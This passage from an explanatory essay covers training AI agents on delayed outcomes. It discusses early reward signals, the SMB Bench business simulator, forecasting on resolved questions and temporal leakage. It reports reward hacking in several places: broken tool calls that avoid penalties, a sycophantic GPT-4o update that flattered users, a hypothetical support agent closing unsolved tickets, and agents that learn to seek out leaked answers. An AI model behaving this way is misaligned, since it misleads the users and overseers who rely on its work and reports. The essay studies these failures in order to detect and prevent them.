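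An example shows why training would favour this. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the agent succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training makes real attempts less likely, and broken calls become more likely as a result. The developers fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures.

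The other fault led Composer to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and write the code. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the editing rate stabilised. They write that it would otherwise have fallen steeply.

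Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its reward but makes those exploits harder to get away with. In a simulation, cheating produces a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This argument is convincing for failures that users notice within an hour, but much weaker for defects that stay hidden for months.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

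OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explained, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may give a thumbs-up to praise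 for a bad plan, then months later regret following the plan.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that offline evaluations before release missed the problem and that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI launched the update because users rated it positively in A/B tests. Those tests had the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied on what users liked in the short term.

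The case doesn't show how much damage the ratings did by themselves, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment, quoted by Willison (2025), was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. OpenAI also didn't need a late outcome to discover the fault, because users complained about the flattery within days. By contrast, when a support agent closes unsolved tickets, each customer sees only one of them, and the company may learn of the pattern only when renewals fall.

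### Checking the signal against the outcome

Monitoring can catch some of these failures early. A developer can track behaviour that the reward doesn't directly measure, as Cursor did with the editing rate. The telephone company could track how often customers reopen tickets, and have people read a sample of closed tickets to check whether the agent solved the problem. Monitoring works for failures that somebody has thought to look for or that show up in a general measure of behaviour.

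Once the developer understands the fault, correcting the reward is often simple, but the correction fixes only that fault. If the company starts penalising repeat calls, for instance, training might favour replies that make it harder for customers to call back.

To check whether the signal still predicts the outcome, the company has to compare predicted renewals with actual ones after 90 days. It can then refit the index, which is called recalibration. In the ticket example, the gap between the predicted 91% and the actual 84.5% is large enough to detect from one day's 1,000 conversations, but the results of those conversations would still take 90 days to arrive.

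Refitting the same index may not be enough. After training, 85% of customers with closed tickets renew, compared with 80% of those with open ones. A refitted index would reduce the benefit of closing a ticket from 13 points to 5, but it would still reward the agent for closing unsolved tickets. The company has to add a signal that separates solved problems from unsolved ones. It should also keep using an older checkpoint for a random group of customers. If renewals differ between the two checkpoints among customers with the same early signals, the new checkpoint is affecting renewals in a way the signals don't capture.

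Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. A company could keep a similar record of which early signals had correctly ranked its past checkpoints. Each entry would require waiting for the final outcome, but the company could then use the record to judge later checkpoints immediately, as long as they didn't behave too differently from the past ones.

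With a two-week signal and a week's turnaround, the agent completes between four and five dependent cycles in the 97 days needed to observe renewals and release a recalibrated version. If the signal fails just after a recalibration, all of those cycles can make the fault worse before any renewal data reveal it. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older policy's data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The company can limit the damage by making smaller updates between recalibrations, but this gives up part of the speed gained from the early signal.

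## Simulated time and records of past outcomes

A developer can train an agent on simulated or recorded outcomes instead of relying on an early signal. A simulator computes the consequences of the agent's actions, so it can cover months of simulated time in hours. Records of past cases already include the outcomes, so the developer doesn't have to wait for them.

### A wholesale business in simulated time

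*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulator for decisions whose effects take weeks to appear. An agent buys fresh produce for a wholesaler over a simulated 90-day quarter. The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with accounts.

Each simulated morning, the agent starts a new conversation with only its own notebook from earlier days. It can search the business's records, compare suppliers' offers and place orders. It can also switch on cover for an account, which makes the simulator buy anything missing from that account's order at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Fixed rules determine what happens during the rest of the day.

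Covering a shortfall looks expensive on the day, but short deliveries can cost more later. If a customer receives 10% less than it ordered for three weeks, it cuts its orders by about two-thirds. The agent's score is the change in the value of the business over the quarter, minus an estimate of the future sales lost by disappointing customers, so neglecting customers in the final weeks doesn't improve the score.

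Each of the six businesses has three versions. Short deliveries affect later orders in the customer-loss version but not in the normal version. In the supplier-shock version, the cheapest supplier also starts to deliver late and cancel more often from day 21. The agent can see the same information on the first morning in all three versions, so it can learn which one it is in only from what happens later.

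The simulator can also restore any morning and rerun it with the same random events. This lets researchers change one decision and measure its effect on the final profit, which a real company cannot do.

In simulated time, the agent's own speed limits how quickly it gets feedback. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that the researchers later trained, makes about seven calls per simulated day. At 5,000 tokens per call and 100 tokens per second, a simulated quarter would take about nine hours.

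### Noticing a delayed effect and acting on it

Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on each of the 18 tasks and obtained 859 valid results. They compared the models with a fixed rule that always buys from the cheapest supplier, orders enough for expected demand plus a small reserve, and never changes:

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Solver that knows the future | $16,923 |
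| Scripted version of wholesalers' practices | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest of the 16) | −$8,667 |

Only three models beat the fixed rule on average, and eight lost money.

A closer analysis of nine of the models covered 323 quarters in which short deliveries reduced later orders. In 69 of these quarters (21%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. In only 12 of the 323 (4%), the model both wrote this and extended cover to all six accounts within three mornings. Grok 4.7 identified the connection in 26 quarters but did not extend cover to all six accounts that quickly in any of them.

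The 4% figure measures how often a model found and corrected the problem, so it leaves out models that avoided it from the start. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, had covered all its accounts by day 14. In one quarter it had first covered only two accounts, but on day 10 it found that the other four had halved their orders and covered them the same morning.

In 50 cases, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote notes calling for more stock after weeks with many empty shelves, but they increased their orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed such cases with larger orders, the final value of the business rose by the equivalent of 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

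### Training on the last weeks of a quarter

Bansal and colleagues used four businesses for training and one for choosing instructions and settings. They kept the sixth for a final test.

Early prototypes used a faster signal that scored each morning's onion order separately. Training raised this daily score, but profit over 90 days fell, and the gains did not carry over to other businesses. A large onion order can score well on its own and still use up storage space or cash that other products need.

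Training a model to imitate past runs also failed. The researchers trained an older model, Qwen3.6-35B, on 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs. It got better at predicting the recorded actions, but 17 of its 24 test runs ended early with errors, and none beat the recorded run it continued. This may be because the records omit the original models' private reasoning.

For Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers instead restored the simulation to a morning between days 60 and 85 of a recorded run and let the model finish the quarter four times. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the recorded run and 0 otherwise. The training program subtracted the average reward of the four attempts from each reward and divided the result by that average. If one attempt in four succeeded, the success scored (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = 3 and each failure scored −1. If all four attempts earned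 the same reward, they had no effect on training.

The run consisted of four updates with 16 attempts each. By the same rough estimate, 30 simulated days take about three hours, so four updates would take around half a day. In a 97-day loop they would take more than a year.

On the test business, the researchers ran the original and trained models for 12 quarters each:

| | Before training | After training |
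|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Times per quarter the model withdrew cover | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Recognition that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The trained model protected customers more consistently, but its gain in profit is uncertain. The difference is $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about $800 to a gain of about $3,800. On the business used to choose settings, the researchers' rule had selected the untrained model.

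Both models received written instructions to cover every account from the first day. The researchers had taken this rule from the training businesses' records, so training mainly helped the model follow a rule that people had already found.

The model was also instructed to hold no more of a product than it could sell before the shop had to reduce the price, which may have done harm. On the test business, the model held 0.89 days of stock on average, while suppliers took 1.32 days to deliver. It made emergency purchases on 72 of the 90 days and spent $11,868 per quarter on them, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Training had started no earlier than day 60, so the model got no practice at building up stock early in a quarter. Bansal and colleagues suggest starting training from mornings earlier in the quarter.

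### Carrying skills over from fast tasks

These results give limited support to the idea that agents can practise on fast tasks and then handle slow ones. Three models beat the fixed rule without training on the simulator, so some of their existing skill carried over. But models that could explain a delayed effect often failed to change their orders in time, and practice on the daily onion score made the slow result worse. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports a similar difficulty in CEO-Bench, which simulates 500 days at a software start-up.

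Training on several weeks of consequences changed the model's behaviour in a business it had never seen. However, that business ran on the same simulator, with the same rules for how customers react. The study therefore shows some carry-over between simulated businesses, but does not establish how much would carry over to a real one.

### Forecasting questions with known answers

A forecasting agent can train on real outcomes without a simulator and without waiting for new events to resolve. Its forecast doesn't affect the event, so a developer can choose a date before a past event resolved, ask the current checkpoint for a forecast using only information published by then, and score the answer immediately. The data are on-policy because the current checkpoint makes the forecast, even if the event took a year to resolve.

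Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they chose a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score, the same squared error that Han and colleagues use in their live loop. The model had 14 billion weights and saw each question once, in date order. In a second experiment, they added about 100,000 automatically generated questions.

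The original model had an average Brier score of 0.215 (lower is better) on 1,265 later questions. Combining seven forecasts from the model trained on the larger set gave a score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. Part of the lead over o1 may come from combining forecasts, since the best model trained on the smaller set scored 0.199.

Turtel and colleagues also had to change the training method because real outcomes are noisy. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and one attempt forecasts 90% while another forecasts 100%. The 100% forecast earns 0.01 more if the event happens and 0.19 less if it doesn't. On average it earns 0.01 less, so the reward correctly favours 90%. But standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so the better forecast scores +1 and the worse one −1 in both cases. The 100% forecast then scores +1 nine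 times out of ten, which pushes the model towards certainty. With standard GRPO, 39% of forecasts were at most 10% or at least 90%, compared with 8% without the division.

In March 2026, Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic reported a similar experiment in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 resolved questions, again with the Brier score as the reward. They tested it on questions from a 2025 tournament, using a scale on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 with training, slightly above the best general models they tested.

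Mantic used 64 questions per batch, so one pass through 10,000 questions gives about 156 updates. If Mantic had to wait three months for new answers before each update, the same pass would take 39 years. The drawback of saving this time is that neither model learned to search for evidence, because both teams gathered it in advance.

### Later information in old records

This method works only if the model cannot find out what happened, and search engines' date filters often let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the filters on 393 resolved forecasting questions, with Google set to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo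 were 81% and 55%. One article about North Korea dated from 2016, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which answered one of the questions.

On 93 questions whose answers had leaked, a model reading only pages without leaks had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than always answering 50%. With the pages that contained the answer or important later information, its score was 0.11. In training, such leaks could also teach an agent to search for pages that reveal the answer, because finding them would earn its highest rewards. That skill would not help it predict future events, for which no such pages exist.

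Even a partial leak has a large effect on the score. Suppose a model without leaked information would give 60% to an event that later happens, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives the general rule that moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth multiplies the error by 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)². A forecast that moves halfway therefore gets three-quarters of the false improvement that a full leak would produce.

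Developers often look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions resolved after that date, and four still did significantly better on the older ones. Models know more about the period just before their training data ends, which makes events soon afterwards easier to forecast. Telling a model to ignore what it knows from after the simulated date doesn't solve leakage either. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge came later.

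The choice of questions can also reveal an answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If developers in 2025 use only questions whose answers are known, they can include this one only if the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

Training can also leak later information, because a model that has learned the result of an election can use it to answer a question about the earlier primaries. Turtel and colleagues avoid this by training in date order and testing only on forecasts made after the last training outcome. Mantic's test covers the second quarter of 2025, but its training questions run to December 2025, so later events could have helped the model even on questions it had not seen. However, Paleka and colleagues point out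 that training in date order trains the model only on short-range forecasts, because it has always just learned about the preceding events.

Archives that preserve each page as it was on a given day prevent many of these leaks. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave models a tool that reads past revisions of Wikipedia. The telephone company would need past versions of its customer files, because an agent that practises on a conversation from March but reads the customer's current file may see that the account closed in May.

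### Actions that nobody tried

Even with perfect records, the telephone company could train its agent only to predict renewals. The agent might become very good at identifying which customers will leave and still not learn how to keep them. If the company has always offered a credit to anyone who threatened to cancel, its records contain no evidence of what those customers would do without one.

Earlier decisions can also distort the records. Suppose a shop sells nine kilograms of potatoes on a day when the shelf is empty for 8 of its 16 opening hours. Demand was probably about 18 kilograms, and Qwen3.8's instructions included this correction. But if the shelf is empty all day, sales are zero and the correction no longer works. An agent that treated sales as demand would order less of the products that had run out, which would reduce sales further.

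A simulator can produce an outcome for any action, including one nobody has tried, but the quality of that outcome depends on the simulator's rules. In SMB Bench, hourly demand follows data from real shops, but the researchers wrote the rules for how restaurants react to short deliveries. They also kept only the delayed effects that did measurable damage, so the benchmark doesn't show how common such effects are in real businesses.

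### Checking a simulator against new outcomes

A small error in how a simulator models people can reverse what an agent learns. Suppose the telephone company's simulator assumes that a $20 credit raises a customer's chance of renewing by 10 percentage points, and a renewal is worth $300. Each credit then appears to earn the company $10 on average, so the agent learns to grant more of them. If the true effect is only 5 points, the company loses an average of $5 on each credit.

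To find out which figure is right, the company has to grant credits at random and compare renewals. By the usual statistical standards, it needs roughly 700 customers in each group, which takes less than two days of conversations, but it then has to wait 90 days to see who renews. The agent can complete hundreds of cycles inside the simulator during that time, but the company can correct the simulator fewer than four times a year.

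A simulator can match past outcomes and still misjudge unusual replies. As with an early signal, training tends to reinforce any unusual reply whose benefit the simulator overestimates, and the old records may contain hardly any examples of it. The error then appears only when real customers respond. Forecasters can also match past outcomes and still be unreliable on new events. Paleka and colleagues consider forecasting unresolved events the best test, but this can take months or years.

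How often a developer needs these slow checks depends on what produces the delay:

| Delayed consequence | How to simulate it | What new outcomes must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A program miscalculates a yearly renewal date | Set a test computer's clock forward | Very little |
| Vegetables spoil in storage | Use measured shelf lives | That storage conditions match |
| A server's disk fills up after six months | Replay recorded traffic at high speed | That traffic stays similar |
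| A restaurant orders less after short deliveries | Fit a model to past reactions | That other restaurants react the same way |
| A customer renews after a new kind of reply | Guess from reactions to other replies | Nearly everything |

In the first three cases, the process is known and mostly mechanical, so a developer can simulate months in minutes with little loss of accuracy. In the last two, the simulator has to predict what people will do.

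Many real tasks combine both kinds. The online shop whose refund code failed after four months could have tested the code on thousands of simulated refunds in an afternoon. The tests would have exposed the defect if one of the simulated customers had asked for the unusual kind of refund.
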